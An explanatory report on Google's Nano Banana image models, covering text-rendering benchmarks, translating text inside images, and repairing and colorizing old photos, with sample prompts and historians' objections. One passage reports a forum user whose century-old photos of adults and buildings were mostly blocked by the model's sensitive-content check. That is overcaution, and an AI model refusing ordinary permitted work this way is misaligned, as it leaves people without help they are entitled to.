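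Qwen-Image-Bench tests Nano Banana 2 and Pro, but not the first Nano Banana. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote its 1,000 prompts in both English and Chinese, with help from professional artists. A judge model scores each image on up to 56 criteria, including text accuracy, with 0 for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work. The team trained the judge on more than 130,000 examples that art-school graduates had scored without knowing which model made them. Li and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes some of the competing models, but they ranked GPT Image 2 first.

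| Score | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, English prompts | 59.59 | 59.33 |
| Overall, Chinese prompts | 59.82 | 59.45 |
| Creative generation, English prompts | 64.49 | 64.54 |
| Creative generation, Chinese prompts | 67.05 | 66.23 |
| Human experts' overall rating, out of 10 | 8.71 | 8.63 |

The two models are practically tied. The "creative generation" criteria include text rendering, but they also cover areas such as storytelling and product design, so the models could tie there and still differ in spelling.

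There is slight evidence of such a difference. Text accuracy separated the 18 models more than any other criterion. Li and colleagues name four models that stay above 60 on text accuracy and two related criteria. Nano Banana 2 is one of them, but Pro is not. This suggests that Pro fell below 60 on at least one of the three, though not necessarily on text accuracy. A model would average 60 if it passed every time, or if it excelled in 60% of its images and failed in the rest, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of the words were right.

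### A harder test of all three models

*GenOlympiad* (2026) runs all three Nano Banana models on prompts that are meant to be at the limit of what image models can do. The overall scores, out of 100, are far apart:

| Model | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| First Nano Banana | 5.5 | 15.3 |

These scores cover much more than text, including physical consistency and instructions that contradict how the world normally works. But text fidelity is one of the areas where *GenOlympiad* finds Pro the best. This finding is the strongest evidence against treating Nano Banana 2 and Pro as equals.

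Part of Pro's overall lead may come from being better at working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong language model, rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the image model's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 without any change to the model. Pro builds on a larger language model than Nano Banana 2 does, which could give it a similar advantage. Rewriting a prompt can help when the image model has to solve a puzzle before drawing, but it can hurt when the model has to copy exact words.

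### Does Nano Banana 2 match Pro?

Google's narrower claim, that Nano Banana 2 renders text more reliably than earlier Flash image models, looks right. It beat the first Nano Banana by 284 points in Google's text-editing votes, and its overall strict score on *GenOlympiad* was more than twice as high. The *GenOlympiad* result is independent of Google, but it doesn't measure only text.

The suggestion that Nano Banana 2 offers Pro's abilities at Flash speed is accurate for ordinary text but less so for difficult requests. Google's raters slightly preferred its text edits to Pro's, and the two models score about the same overall on Qwen-Image-Bench. Pro is clearly better on the hardest prompts. The choice between them probably matters less than proofreading for the library's poster, but Pro is the safer choice for a dense infographic that also requires some reasoning.

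Anyone who needs many similar images can get a more relevant number by generating a batch from the real prompt, proofreading every image and counting the ones with no errors. Small batches can mislead, however. If the true failure rate is f, the chance that n independent images are all perfect is (1 − f)^n. With 20 images, that chance is still 5% when f is about 14%, so 20 perfect images don't rule out a failure rate of one in seven. With 60 perfect images, the same calculation puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 5%. At launch prices, 60 images at 1K cost about four dollars.

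## Translating the text inside an image

In-image translation replaces the words in a picture with their translation and keeps everything else the same. This is harder for the model than drawing text from a prompt, because it also has to find the words and work out what they mean. A librarian who asks Nano Banana 2 for a Hindi version of the book-sale poster may not read Hindi, and so could print a mistake that would have been obvious in English.

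### The five steps

A system that translates the text in an image must read the words, translate them, remove the original lettering, rebuild the background behind it and set the new words in a matching style.

Reading the text in an image includes working out which pieces belong together. Software that reads straight across a two-column menu will pair dishes with the wrong descriptions. *VISTA-Bench* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to read and group the text in its test images, and people then corrected the output. They changed the text or the grouping in about 43% of images across ten widely used languages.

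Even two or three words can be mistranslated. *IMTBench* (Lyu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows a sign whose correct translation is "Teacher's Lounge". A commercial system from the Chinese company Tencent translated it as "Teacher's Rest Room", which many English speakers would take for a toilet.

After removing the old lettering, the system has to fill in the background behind it, such as wood grain or sky. The image file has no record of that background, so the system makes it up, a process called inpainting. This is much harder when the letters run across a face or patterned fabric than when they are on a plain wall. The new words then need a suitable font, color, size and angle, and they have to fit even if the translation is twice as long.

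### Separate programs or a single model

Older systems give these steps to separate programs, so the user can correct the translation before it goes into the picture. If the last program takes its letters from a font file, it will also spell the approved words correctly, and the pixels away from the text can stay unchanged.

But mistakes carry forward. If the text-recognition program misreads a 7 as a 1, the other programs will typeset the wrong number. The result can also look bad. *FlowTranslator* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that early systems that erased the old words and pasted in new ones left visible seams, mismatched lettering and damaged textures.

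Nano Banana 2 does the whole job in response to one instruction. It can blend new letters into the lighting and perspective of the scene, which pasted text often fails to match. But the user doesn't automatically get a written translation to check, the letters may be malformed, and the model may change things far from the text. (Users can recover the missing check by asking for the translation as ordinary text first.)

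Lyu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,500 images in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The Nano Banana model they tested was the first one, since they cite Google's Gemini 2.5 report for it. The table compares it with Tencent's system, which uses separate steps. The translation score measures how closely the meaning matches a reference translation, and the background score measures how closely the areas without text match a reference image. An AI judge rates how natural the result looks. All three scores run from 0 to 100.

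| Type of image | Translation, first Nano Banana | Translation, Tencent | Background, first Nano Banana | Background, Tencent | Natural look, first Nano Banana | Natural look, Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 62.9 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 88.2 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Web pages | 76.8 | 77.2 | 71.3 | 86.4 | 68.8 | 83.7 |
| Photographed scenes | 67.8 | 66.1 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Slides | 76.9 | 77.0 | 60.0 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 89.3 |

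Tencent's system and the first Nano Banana have almost the same translation scores. Tencent's system was better at preserving the background of documents, web pages and slides, while Nano Banana did better on photographed scenes. The result for scenes is less reliable than it looks because Lyu and colleagues used AI image editors to make the reference images. A system that left the original background alone could therefore lose points for not matching a redrawn one.

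The published overall scores are much further apart, at 80.2 for Tencent and 56.4 for the first Nano Banana. Most of this gap comes from a fourth score, which measures whether the words in the picture match a separate written translation from the same system. The published prompt asks the model only for an image, so the first Nano Banana's very low marks (1.1 for web pages, for example) may just reflect the lack of a written translation. Without the fourth score, the averages are 76.2 and 70.5. The translation score also needs text, so it deserves some caution too.

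Developers who need a predictable layout still have good reasons to keep the steps separate. *BOOM* (2025), which describes a system for translating lecture slides, rejected redrawing them with image-generation models because repeated edits gradually made the slides less clear. The system places the translated text by rule instead. This gradual loss of clarity is also a reason to make every language version of a poster from the original file, rather than making the Tamil version from the Hindi one.

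*FlowTranslator* compromises by using separate programs to read and translate the text, then an image model to redraw only the areas that contain it. In a test on 1,280 photographs with English text, Li and colleagues supplied the Chinese translations and the positions of the words, so the system only had to draw them. The drawn text matched the required text exactly 40.1% of the time, more often than with six other editing systems. Its image model is fairly small, so this figure is a poor guide to Nano Banana 2, but it shows that an image model can often draw the words wrong even when given the correct translation.

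### Google's wildlife sign

The sign in Google's launch example reads "Native Wildlife: Please Observe from a Distance." The first prompt Raisinghani published is for a small sign made of recycled material, with delicate script, drawings of local birds and flowers, and a fern nearby. The follow-up instruction is to "localize it to an Indian setting" and include a Hindi translation of all the text.

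That is a request for localization, which goes well beyond translation, so the model is free to replace the fern, the birds, the flowers and even the sign itself. This makes sense for a nature reserve in India, where a sign about native wildlife should show local species. But it would be a mistake for a park in Canada that wants to help Hindi-speaking visitors, because the sign would show the wrong birds.

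The Canadian park needs a narrower instruction:

> Translate the text on this sign from English into Hindi. Put the Hindi in the same place as the English, at a similar size and in a similar style of lettering. Do not change anything else. Keep the sign, the drawings of birds and flowers, the fern, the lighting and the background exactly the same.

This still leaves the choice of Hindi words to the model. A safer request supplies them:

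> Replace "Native Wildlife: Please Observe from a Distance." with "स्थानीय वन्यजीव: कृपया दूर से देखें।" Copy the Hindi exactly. Do not change anything else in the picture.

Someone who knows Hindi should approve the wording before it goes into the image, when word choices are much easier to settle. The first word here, स्थानीय, means "local", and a naturalist might prefer देशी, which is closer to "indigenous".

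Neither instruction guarantees that the rest of the sign will stay the same, because the model probably redraws all of it. The narrower wording makes an unrequested change easy to recognize as an error. If the prompt asks for "an Indian setting", a new bird could be either an error or part of the requested setting.

### Advertising and other uses

Google's demo app, Global Ad Localizer, also combines translation with changes to the picture. An advertiser might want a different street in the background but wouldn't want the shape of the product's bottle to change. The demo shows that the model can produce such ads, but Fortin and Alessio don't report how many were good enough to publish.

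Nano Banana 2 also powers suggestions in Google Ads when advertisers create campaigns, according to Raisinghani, who doesn't say whether these include translations.

Companies were working on this problem with other systems before Nano Banana 2 came out. In *Human + AI for Accelerating Ad Localization Evaluation* (2025), Rajgarhia, Dalmia and colleagues combined separate programs for finding text, filling in the background, translating and replacing the words, with people overseeing the process. They tried it for six locales (combinations of language and region) and judged the ads accurate and coherent, but they give only examples, without an error rate.

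Online shops translate product pictures in bulk. In *Vectra*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) at the e-commerce company Alibaba point out that a single mistranslated or invented product feature could break consumer protection law. Their scoring method therefore multiplies accuracy by style instead of averaging them, so a beautiful picture can't make up for a false claim.

Film companies need a film's logo to keep its style in every language. *LoGAN*, from Netflix, takes the approved translation, draws the characters one at a time and then arranges them, and an AI model checks the result. It draws the characters separately because image editors such as Nano Banana can resize or arrange letters wrongly when the layout is complex.

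### Tests in other languages

Google DeepMind lists "localized text rendering across several languages" among the intended uses of Nano Banana 2 in the model card, but the card's list of tests doesn't include translation. On the developer page, the company also lists better international text rendering as an improvement, but doesn't quantify it.

*MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) is the most useful independent test. It uses 300 poster designs, each in 12 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Dutch, English, Hebrew, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Vietnamese and Yoruba. Because the design stays the same, a drop in the score probably comes from the language itself. The model receives an instruction in English, such as replacing one quoted word with another. Native speakers checked the translations in advance, so the model doesn't have to translate.

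An AI judge scored the results from 0 to 5. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of native speakers on a sample of 240 images.

| Score, out of 5 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 1.5 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 4.69 | 4.07 | 2.79 |
| Correct script (accents, letter forms, direction) | 4.79 | 4.50 | 3.21 |
| Followed the instruction | 3.77 | 3.11 | 2.13 |
| Edit blends in | 3.63 | 3.46 | 2.20 |
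| Rest of the picture unchanged | 3.15 | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| Overall, English | 4.10 | 4.05 | 2.98 |
| Overall, other languages | 4.00 | 3.53 | 2.49 |

Nano Banana 2 came first overall. It only narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in English, and most of its lead came from the other languages, where its score hardly fell. This is good evidence for Google's claim of better international text. It doesn't show that the model is equally good in every language, because the published breakdown by language combines all 12 models. Across those models, the score fell most for Hebrew (0.86 points below English), Arabic (0.78) and Bengali (0.70), and least for Dutch and Spanish (0.18 each). The test doesn't include Hindi. Bengali is the nearest guide, since both scripts join consonants and attach vowel signs to them.

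Another reason for caution is that only 45 of the 300 designs require the model to replace words, the edit that most resembles translation. The others require it to delete, insert, recolor, move or resize text, or change the font.

The model scored lowest on leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Measurements of the pixels outside the edited area look better, and Nano Banana 2 led the other models on all of them, but those pixels still didn't match the original exactly. The reported average PSNR, a measure of pixel error, implies that color values in a typical image were off by roughly 7 on a scale of 0 to 255. Resizing the files for comparison may explain part of that difference. The average squared error is about three times what the PSNR figure implies, so some images must have changed much more than the typical one.

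*UltraText Bench* also covers two languages and scores Nano Banana 2 at 97.00, against 91.45 for ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro. It too supplies the words and tests only whether the model can draw them.

Most tests of translating text in images don't require the model to draw the translated text. *VISTA-Bench* tests how well AI models translate the text in 2,228 images covering 22 languages. The models answer in ordinary text, and a judge model checks each answer against a list of requirements written for that image. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 77.6 out of 100, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74.2. Burmese was the hardest language to translate from for all six models that Lv and colleagues analyzed by language. Nano Banana 2 is based on an older model, Gemini 3 Flash, so it probably doesn't translate better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It is therefore likely to make some translation errors, even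 if it draws every letter perfectly.

*ImgMT* (Uramová, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) covers far more languages (129), using diagrams and maps from Wikimedia Commons that volunteers have labeled in several languages. It measures how accurately a system finds, reads and translates the text, but leaves redrawn images to future work.

| Test | Languages | Task | Nano Banana models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
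| *IMTBench* | 9 | Translate and redraw | First Nano Banana | 56.4 overall, or 70.5 without the disputed score |
| *Vectra* | Chinese into 5 | Translate and redraw product images | First Nano Banana and Pro | People ranked them with five other systems, to test scoring methods |
| *MULTITEXTEDIT* | 12 | Edit supplied text | Nano Banana 2 | 4.01 out of 5 |
| *UltraText Bench* | 2 | Draw supplied text | Nano Banana 2 | 97.00 |
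| *VISTA-Bench* | 22 | Translate into plain text | None | Not applicable |
| *ImgMT* | 129 | Translate into plain text | None | Not applicable |

None of these benchmarks tests Nano Banana 2 on the whole job of translating the text in an image. The evidence supports using it to put a translation that someone has already approved into the image. Its own translations may be good, but the benchmarks don't measure them.

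### Common failures and how to check for them

**Mistranslation.** Labels are especially risky because they provide so little context. In *ImgMT*, the average piece of text is about nine characters long, and around 60% are proper names. "Spring" on a diagram could be a season, a water source or a coil of metal. The best protection is to supply an approved translation, as in the wildlife example. Someone without a translator can at least ask a different AI model to translate the finished picture back into English. This should reveal a reversed meaning or a wrong date, but it will probably miss clumsy grammar or a rude tone.

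A model may translate the headline and leave a button, a caption or the text on a package in English. *FlowTranslator* describes one way this can happen. When the text covers only a small part of the picture, the image model arrives at almost the same result whether it is told to draw the old words or the new ones, so the edit never starts and the old words remain. Google hasn't said whether Nano Banana 2 works in a similar way. Users can catch missed text by listing every piece of text in the original and checking each one in the new version, though this is tedious. The list should also include any words that are meant to stay unchanged, such as a shop sign in the background.

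A translation may be too long for the space the original text occupied. "Speed limit" has 11 characters including the space, while the German "Geschwindigkeitsbegrenzung" has 26. In a box 220 pixels wide, that reduces the room for each character from 20 pixels to about 8, and small text is a known weakness of the model. The model may shrink the word, break it in a strange place or let it run over the picture. It is better to ask the translator for a shorter word, such as "Tempolimit" (10 letters), than to rely on the model to fit the longer one. The reviewer should check the image at full size for overlapping lines, cut-off endings and labels that have moved away from the things they describe.

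In the wildlife example, the English has 40 letters and the suggested Hindi has only about 15 letter groups, so the Hindi needs less width. But each group contains more detail, with marks above and below the line, so a higher resolution may help more than a wider sign.

**Broken letters.** In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, consonants can merge, so न and द become न्द in हिन्दी ("Hindi"). The short "i" sign in the same word appears to the left of its consonant but is pronounced after it. Arabic runs from right to left, and most of its letters change shape depending on their neighbors. If a model draws the letters separately or in the wrong order, Arabic speakers may be unable to read the word, even if it looks convincing to other people. *MULTITEXTEDIT* found reversed order and distorted letters in Hebrew and Arabic, and missing marks in Bengali, Vietnamese and Yoruba. For example,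 the Vietnamese word mẹ ("mother") becomes me ("tamarind") without its dot.

A designer who can't read the script can type the approved translation in a word processor, enlarge it and compare it with the picture shape by shape. This catches missing marks and wrongly separated letters if the fonts are similar, but it is a poor substitute for a native reader when the lettering is decorative. As explained earlier, text-recognition software is unreliable for detecting malformed letters.

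**Changed names and numbers.** A model allowed to localize might reasonably turn dollars into rupees or miles into kilometers, even though the shop hasn't set a price in rupees. It may also translate brand names that should stay the same, or keep the original when a local name exists. *LoGAN* gives the example of *Zootopia*, which is *Zootropolis* in Turkish. The prompt should list the names, prices, dates and units to copy exactly, and the reviewer should compare each one with the original. The prompt should also say which digits to use. In many Arabic-speaking countries, 5 is commonly written as ٥, which a reader used to Western digits could mistake for a zero.

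**Unrequested changes to the picture.** Wu and colleagues' list of 14 visual defects is a good checklist for these changes. For elements other than text, it covers size, color, position, sharpness, and invented or missing objects. Reviewers can put the original and translated images in separate layers in a photo editor and switch between them to spot small movements. If only the lettering is good, they can cut out that area and place it over the original photo, which keeps the rest of the picture unchanged. The edges may need some work.

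Wu and colleagues told their human reviewers that they didn't need to know the foreign language because they were judging only the visuals. A small project can divide the work in the same way, with a designer comparing the pictures and a native reader checking the words. The native reader should see the finished image at the size the public will see it, since the model may miscopy a correct translation from the prompt.

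## Repairing and colorizing an old photo

If a stain covers a great-grandmother's mouth in an old photo, the model has to make up a mouth, and the family may have no other picture to compare it with.

People use the Nano Banana models to repair damage in old photos, such as tears, stains and fading, and to colorize black-and-white pictures. Many users ask for both in one prompt. Their accounts suggest that colorization causes more unwanted changes than repair, though nearly all of them are about the first Nano Banana or Nano Banana Pro.

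### Bressane's colorized photos

Rodrigo Bressane, who had worked on photo restoration since before AI tools existed, posted a widely shared series of colorized historical photos on X on 26 August 2025. Bressane used the first Nano Banana, so the series is weak evidence about Nano Banana 2.

The series included *Migrant Mother*, Winston Churchill in 1941 and the workers eating lunch on a skyscraper beam. According to BGR's *Someone Used Google's Nano Banana AI To Colorize Old Photos*, Bressane ran the model through Freepik, a design app, with the prompt "Restore and colorize the picture without altering, removing, or adding any detail or element." The app returned four versions, so the posted pictures may be the best of several attempts.

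BGR wrote that the pictures kept the original details, except in the photo of Marines raising the flag on Iwo Jima, where the model changed the flag. Bressane found the flag "too perfect" and the colors too saturated, but called the result stunning. BGR doesn't mention checking the other pictures beyond looking at them.

Famous photos are also an easy test, because the model may have seen many copies of them in training, including versions colored by hand. It has probably never seen another copy of a family snapshot.

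### What other users found

One of the best-documented failures of the first Nano Banana is its edit of a portrait of Margaret Thompson from around 1885. Myers's *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records* shows a close-up from the original photo beside edits made with Photoshop and Nano Banana. Both edits were meant to convert the picture to black and white, adjust the contrast and remove spots, but Nano Banana also changed the mouth, nose and neckline, distorted an ear and left out a brooch. Losing the brooch is serious because it can help a family historian identify or date a portrait.

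*Photo editing using Gemini* is more positive about the same model, which was given the prompt "Enhance and colourise" and a family photo from a Swansea park in 1949. It calls Nano Banana the first AI image tool its writer had used that edited the original picture without distorting faces beyond recognition. The model colored the man's shirt blue, but the account gives no evidence that this was the shirt's real color.

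With Nano Banana Pro, several users got good repairs but had problems when they added color. In Riverbend Journal's *Pushing the Limits* (2025), a family historian uploaded the only picture of two great-great-grandparents as a young couple, a reproduction from a family history book. The prompt "restore and increase resolution" produced what the writer called a very accurate rendition. When the next prompt was "add color", the model removed furniture, added a window and replaced the carpet with a wooden floor. The repair may also have been less accurate than it first seemed, since the writer later noticed what might be a third foot in it.

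Fstoppers' *How To Easily Restore Damaged Family Photos With Photoshop's New AI* describes Anthony Morganti's similar experience with Pro inside Photoshop. When he asked it to repair an old print and remove the yellow cast, the faces stayed recognizable. On another photo, it removed pen circles drawn around certain people. But when he asked it to "repair, restore, and colorize", it changed hats, costume details and a dog.

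Pro can also fail when it isn't asked to add color. Lon Seidman tried it on toy camera pictures and digital photos from the late 1990s, some of them only 320 by 240 pixels. In Lon.TV's *Using Gemini AI's “Nano Banana Pro” To Enhance Old Digital Photos*, Seidman reports many striking improvements, but the texture of a dog's fur changed noticeably, and in a picture of Seidman running with the dog, the face "was clearly not my own". Even a 1K output has about 14 pixels for each one in a 320 by 240 original.

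Seidman also restored a 1994 Polaroid of an Apple PowerBook and had to tell the model what was in the picture. The model replaced the word "Macintosh" on the computer with "Powerbook". If Seidman's hint included the product name, the hint may have caused the error.

Google has promoted Pro for this work. Its developer tutorial, *Build a photo restoration app using Genkit Go and Nano Banana Pro*, uses the model to repair and colorize a Library of Congress photo, and the only comment on the result is "Success!"

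Few accounts are definitely about Nano Banana 2. The most detailed is Al Tawil's (2026) tutorial, *Restoring Old & Family Photographs*, which recommends the model for most family photos and Pro for severe damage and large groups. It offers a careful method but no test results. In *What is 'Nano Banana'?*, Robart restored many photos for a family history book and was very pleased with them overall, although an attempt to brighten a boy's eyes made them look "googly". It is unclear which model Robart used. The article is undated and mentions only the two earlier models, but Robart used the Gemini app's Thinking mode, which switched to Nano Banana 2 in February 2026.

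In *Problem with restoring old photographs*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ivan_Muraviev complained that Nano Banana's check for sensitive material blocked most of the century-old photos they tried, even though the photos showed only adults and old buildings. A reply suggested switching to Pro but did not explain the refusals.

These reports show which parts of a picture are worth checking, but not how often each model fails, since people tend to publish their most impressive or most alarming results.

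### Repairing a photo

The first step is a good scan. Allen, in *Restore your family photos in 60 seconds*, recommends at least 600 dots per inch (dpi), saved as a PNG or TIFF. Al Tawil suggests the same resolution for a 10 by 15 cm print, 1,200 dpi for smaller prints and at least 2,400 dpi for negatives and slides. A repeatedly saved JPEG is a poor starting point because the model may treat compression marks as part of the picture. Al Tawil also advises turning off the scanner's dust removal and sharpening, and scanning the back of the print, which may have a date or a name.

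The unedited scan is worth keeping even if the restoration looks perfect. A 10 by 15 cm print scanned at 600 dpi is about 2,360 by 3,540 pixels, or 8.4 megapixels, and even a 2K output would have only about half as many pixels. In a group photo, a face 5 mm wide on the print would be about 118 pixels wide in the scan but only about 42 in a 1K output. Al Tawil recommends cleaning the dust off faces narrower than about 40 pixels but leaving them soft. That limit is only a rule of thumb, but the model would have to invent most of the detail to make a face that small look sharp.

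Repair should come before colorization. Otherwise the model may color a stain as if it were part of a dress, and the user can't tell whether the repair or the colorization caused a change. *Family Photo Restoration* (Allen, 2025) follows this order, with one prompt for the damage and a second for tone and color, which the user runs on the repaired copy.

The prompt should describe the damage and its location. A good example is Robart's prompt for a portrait of a boy, which described a large vertical tear down the center and listed what it crossed, including the jacket, shirt and bow tie. Naming the contents of the picture is riskier if the user isn't sure of them, because the model may draw whatever the prompt mentions.

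The prompt also needs to specify what must stay the same and how to treat areas that nobody can make out. Al Tawil recommends leaving those areas soft. This is good advice because asking the model to make everything sharp effectively asks it to invent detail. Muraviev, for example, asked in one prompt for a historical scene "reimagined in photorealism" with every detail visible.

A prompt for repair alone might look like this:

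> In this photograph, repair the tear from the top edge to the man's left shoulder, the white crease across the bottom right corner and the dust spots on the wall. Make each repaired area match what is around it. Keep the photograph black and white, with its original grain, contrast and borders. Keep all faces, hands, clothing, jewelry, objects and lettering exactly as they are. If an area is too blurred to make out, leave it blurred.

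Most of these instructions describe what to keep, which fits the advice in Google Cloud's prompting guide to avoid negative wording. Al Tawil's prompts are mostly prohibitions, and the users' accounts don't show which approach works better. Neither approach guarantees a faithful result, and the flag in Bressane's photo changed even though Bressane told the model not to alter anything.

If the repair fails, it is better to improve the prompt and run it again on the original scan than to ask the model to correct its own output, because a face that has already drifted from the original may drift further. Robart once got a picture that looked nothing like the original, failed again in the same chat, and then deleted the chat and started over. Al Tawil sets a limit of about three successive edits. The method here uses at most two, one for repair and one for color.

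The user can then compare the result with the scan by switching between layers, as with a translated picture. Anything outside the damaged areas that moves or changes shape is a fault. The user should spend the most time on faces, especially the eyes, the teeth and the line of the mouth, and then count the hands and feet. Jewelry, buttons and lettering are small enough for the model to lose or rewrite, as it did with the brooch and the word "Macintosh". The edges also need checking, because the model may crop the picture or remove a border that helps to date the print.

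A relative who knew the person can be a better judge of a face than any software. But people get used to a restored picture, so it is best to show them the original first.

If the model repairs a tear well but changes a face, the user can lay only the repaired area over the original scan, as with translated lettering, though the grain may need some matching. Photoshop's Generative Fill can also limit an edit to a selected area, which works better for a scratch on a wall than selecting the whole photo.

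### Why a gray photo doesn't contain its colors

A color image file stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A black-and-white image needs only one number, for brightness. Software commonly converts color to gray with the formula

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

where Y is the gray value. Green has the largest weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it.

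Suppose a red coat has the values (200, 30, 30) and a teal coat has (30, 100, 116). The red coat's gray value is 59.8 + 17.6 + 3.4 = 80.8, and the teal coat's is 9.0 + 58.7 + 13.2 = 80.9. Both round to 81, so the coats look identical in the gray picture, and no software can tell from that number which coat was which. There are about 16.8 million possible colors but only 256 gray values, so each gray value stands for about 65,000 colors on average.

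The colors in real photos are even less certain because film doesn't follow this formula. Riggs (2022) points out in *All photographs are products of their time* that different negative emulsions (the light-sensitive coatings on film) responded to different parts of the color spectrum, and that developing and printing changed the tones again. The last column of this table is for a hypothetical film that responds equally to green and blue but not to red.

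| Color | Red, green, blue | Gray value from the formula | Gray value on film that ignores red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200, 30, 30 | 81 | 30 |
| Teal | 30, 100, 116 | 81 | 108 |
| Halfway between them | 115, 65, 73 | 81 | 69 |

The two coats are easy to tell apart on this film, but only for someone who knows which film the photographer used. Otherwise, a dark coat in an old portrait could be either a dark color or bright red.

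A colorizing program therefore has to guess from context. It can recognize grass or a face and choose a common color for it, but a coat could be almost any color. Hyperallergic's *The Limits of Colorization of Historical Images by AI* explains that an older model was penalized more in training for colors further from the truth, so when two colors were equally likely, it chose one in between. For the two coats, that would be the dull brownish red in the last row, which is wrong for both.

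The Nano Banana models sometimes choose vivid colors. In *AI Colorization Rabbit Hole*, Toback (2026) gave the same 1950s portrait to about a dozen tools with the prompt "Colorize this photo." Gemini made the tie an almost electric blue and gave the face a blush that looked airbrushed. Toback thought its result looked the most obviously artificial and preferred several others, including ChatGPT's. Toback published the post three days before Google released Nano Banana 2, so an earlier version made the picture. The post doesn't give the tie's real color, so the ranking reflects only how believable the colors looked.

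### Adding color

Evidence outside the photo can confirm some colors. The best evidence is the object itself, such as a medal or a wedding dress that the family still has. A later color photo of the same house may show the color of its brickwork, though someone could have repainted the door. Military uniforms, flags, team kits and product packaging often have documented colors. Letters and diaries sometimes mention the color of clothes, and some official records give the color of a person's eyes or hair.

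Relatives' memories can help, but it matters whether they are remembering or guessing. When a reader asked about the baby's hair in the colored picture on Riverbend Journal, the writer guessed that it was close to black because most of the family had very dark hair, but added that a few relatives were blond. The family's hair colors suggest that the baby's hair was probably dark, but they don't confirm it.

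The gray value sometimes narrows the choice. If a company sold a car only in cream and dark green, and the car in the photo is nearly white, cream is the obvious answer. This reasoning doesn't work for the red and teal coats.

The color prompt should include everything the user knows and ask for restraint with the rest:

> Add color to this black-and-white photograph and change nothing else. The woman's coat is dark green, the car is cream and the boy's hair is light brown. Use muted colors for everything else. Keep the light and dark areas exactly as they are. Keep every face, hand, piece of clothing and object the same, including the furniture, walls and floor.

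Al Tawil also recommends muted colors where the original colors are unknown. They usually look better than saturated ones, but they are no more accurate, and mistakes may be harder to notice. For uniforms and similar objects, Al Tawil asks the model to name the reference it used. The user should look up that reference, because the model could name a real uniform and still color it wrongly.

A good way to check the result is to convert the colored picture back to gray with the same formula, resize it to match the repaired copy and place one over the other. In a photo editor's "Difference" mode, identical areas turn black and changed areas appear brighter. If the model had only added color, the whole picture would be nearly black. The invented window in the Riverbend Journal picture would probably appear as a bright shape on the wall.

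Some differences are harmless. A faint overall glow usually means that the model changed the contrast, and thin outlines around everything suggest that the two images don't quite line up. A bright patch on a face or a necklace needs a closer look. The check can't detect a wrong color, though. If the model painted a teal coat red, the coat would still pass because both colors have the same gray value.

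The user can also keep the model's colors without its redrawing by placing the colored picture over the repaired copy and setting the upper layer to "Color" mode. The editor then takes the color from the upper layer and the brightness, which contains nearly all the fine detail, from the lower one. A mouth that the model changed returns to its earlier shape. If the model moved something or invented a window, patches of color will be in the wrong places, and it is better to run the prompt again.

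### Objections from historians and archivists

Some critics think nobody should restore photos this way, however good the software gets. PetaPixel's *‘Restoring’ Old Photos With AI Is a Fundamentally Broken Concept* (2026) borrows its argument from art conservators in Florence who disliked the word "restoration" and preferred to protect what was there and add nothing. The writer argues that if a scan is soft, the missing details "must be built and inserted", whether by a person or an AI. The article's examples come from a different company's tool, which made a man in a group portrait unrecognizable.

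Restore Old Photos Now, a restoration business, replies that accepting damage as part of a photo's history is a privilege. A family may not be able to take that view if it has only a few pictures and a flood has stuck them together. This is a good reason to want a repaired copy, but it doesn't answer the point about invented details, which could matter even more when there are no other pictures to compare.

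Members of FamilySearch, a large family history site, discussed which photo edits are acceptable in *Please ban AI generated images*, a thread started by JonoT. Alan E. Brown, a forum administrator, argued that the rules should depend on what an edit does, not on which tool was used. Brown would allow people to remove dust, creases, tears and water stains, because these were not part of the original scene, but not to add color or facial expressions. Another member, Adrian Bruce, pointed out that users often don't know whether their software uses AI.

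Brown's distinction is sensible, but people have to apply it to the finished picture as well as the request. This rule would have allowed removing spots from Margaret Thompson's portrait, but the model also changed the face and left out the brooch. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) also found invented textures and color shifts in Nano Banana 2's restorations.

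Colorization has had critics for much longer. In 2020, historians objected to YouTube channels that colored and sharpened old film. Emily Mark-Fitzgerald of University College Dublin said that color leads people to treat photographs as an "uncomplicated" window onto the past, according to PetaPixel's *Stop Upscaling and Colorizing Photos and Videos, Historians Say* (2020). Luke McKernan, a curator at the British Library, objected that the results are subjective interpretations of the material. In TechSpot's *Historians are rejecting the work of YouTubers that upscale old video footage*, Elizabeth Peck of Neural Love, a company that makes such videos, replied that removing noise and imperfections returns a film to its original state. That may justify removing scratches, but it can't justify adding color that the film never had. Other defenders argue that color attracts people who would otherwise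 never watch old footage, according to Fstoppers' *A Group of Historians Is Arguing to End the Coloring and Modernization*.

Riggs, a historian at Durham University, disputes the idea that color shows the past as people saw it. Color photography has existed since the late 19th century, but photographers often chose black and white because it was easier to develop, print and circulate. Color film never had a single look, since the colors varied with the film and changed as prints aged. Riggs accepts colorization for entertainment and creative work but prefers that the edit be identified.

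Colorizers often respond to criticism by saying that they make a new image and leave the original alone. In *Past caring*, Riggs (2025) calls this disingenuous because colored copies can appear ahead of the originals in online searches. The copies also enter the picture libraries that publishers use. Colored photos of the Tutankhamun excavation have appeared without acknowledgment in an art magazine and a Royal Mail stamp brochure. The writer of Riverbend Journal had a similar concern and decided not to attach the repaired portrait to an online family tree, because other genealogists would quickly copy it.

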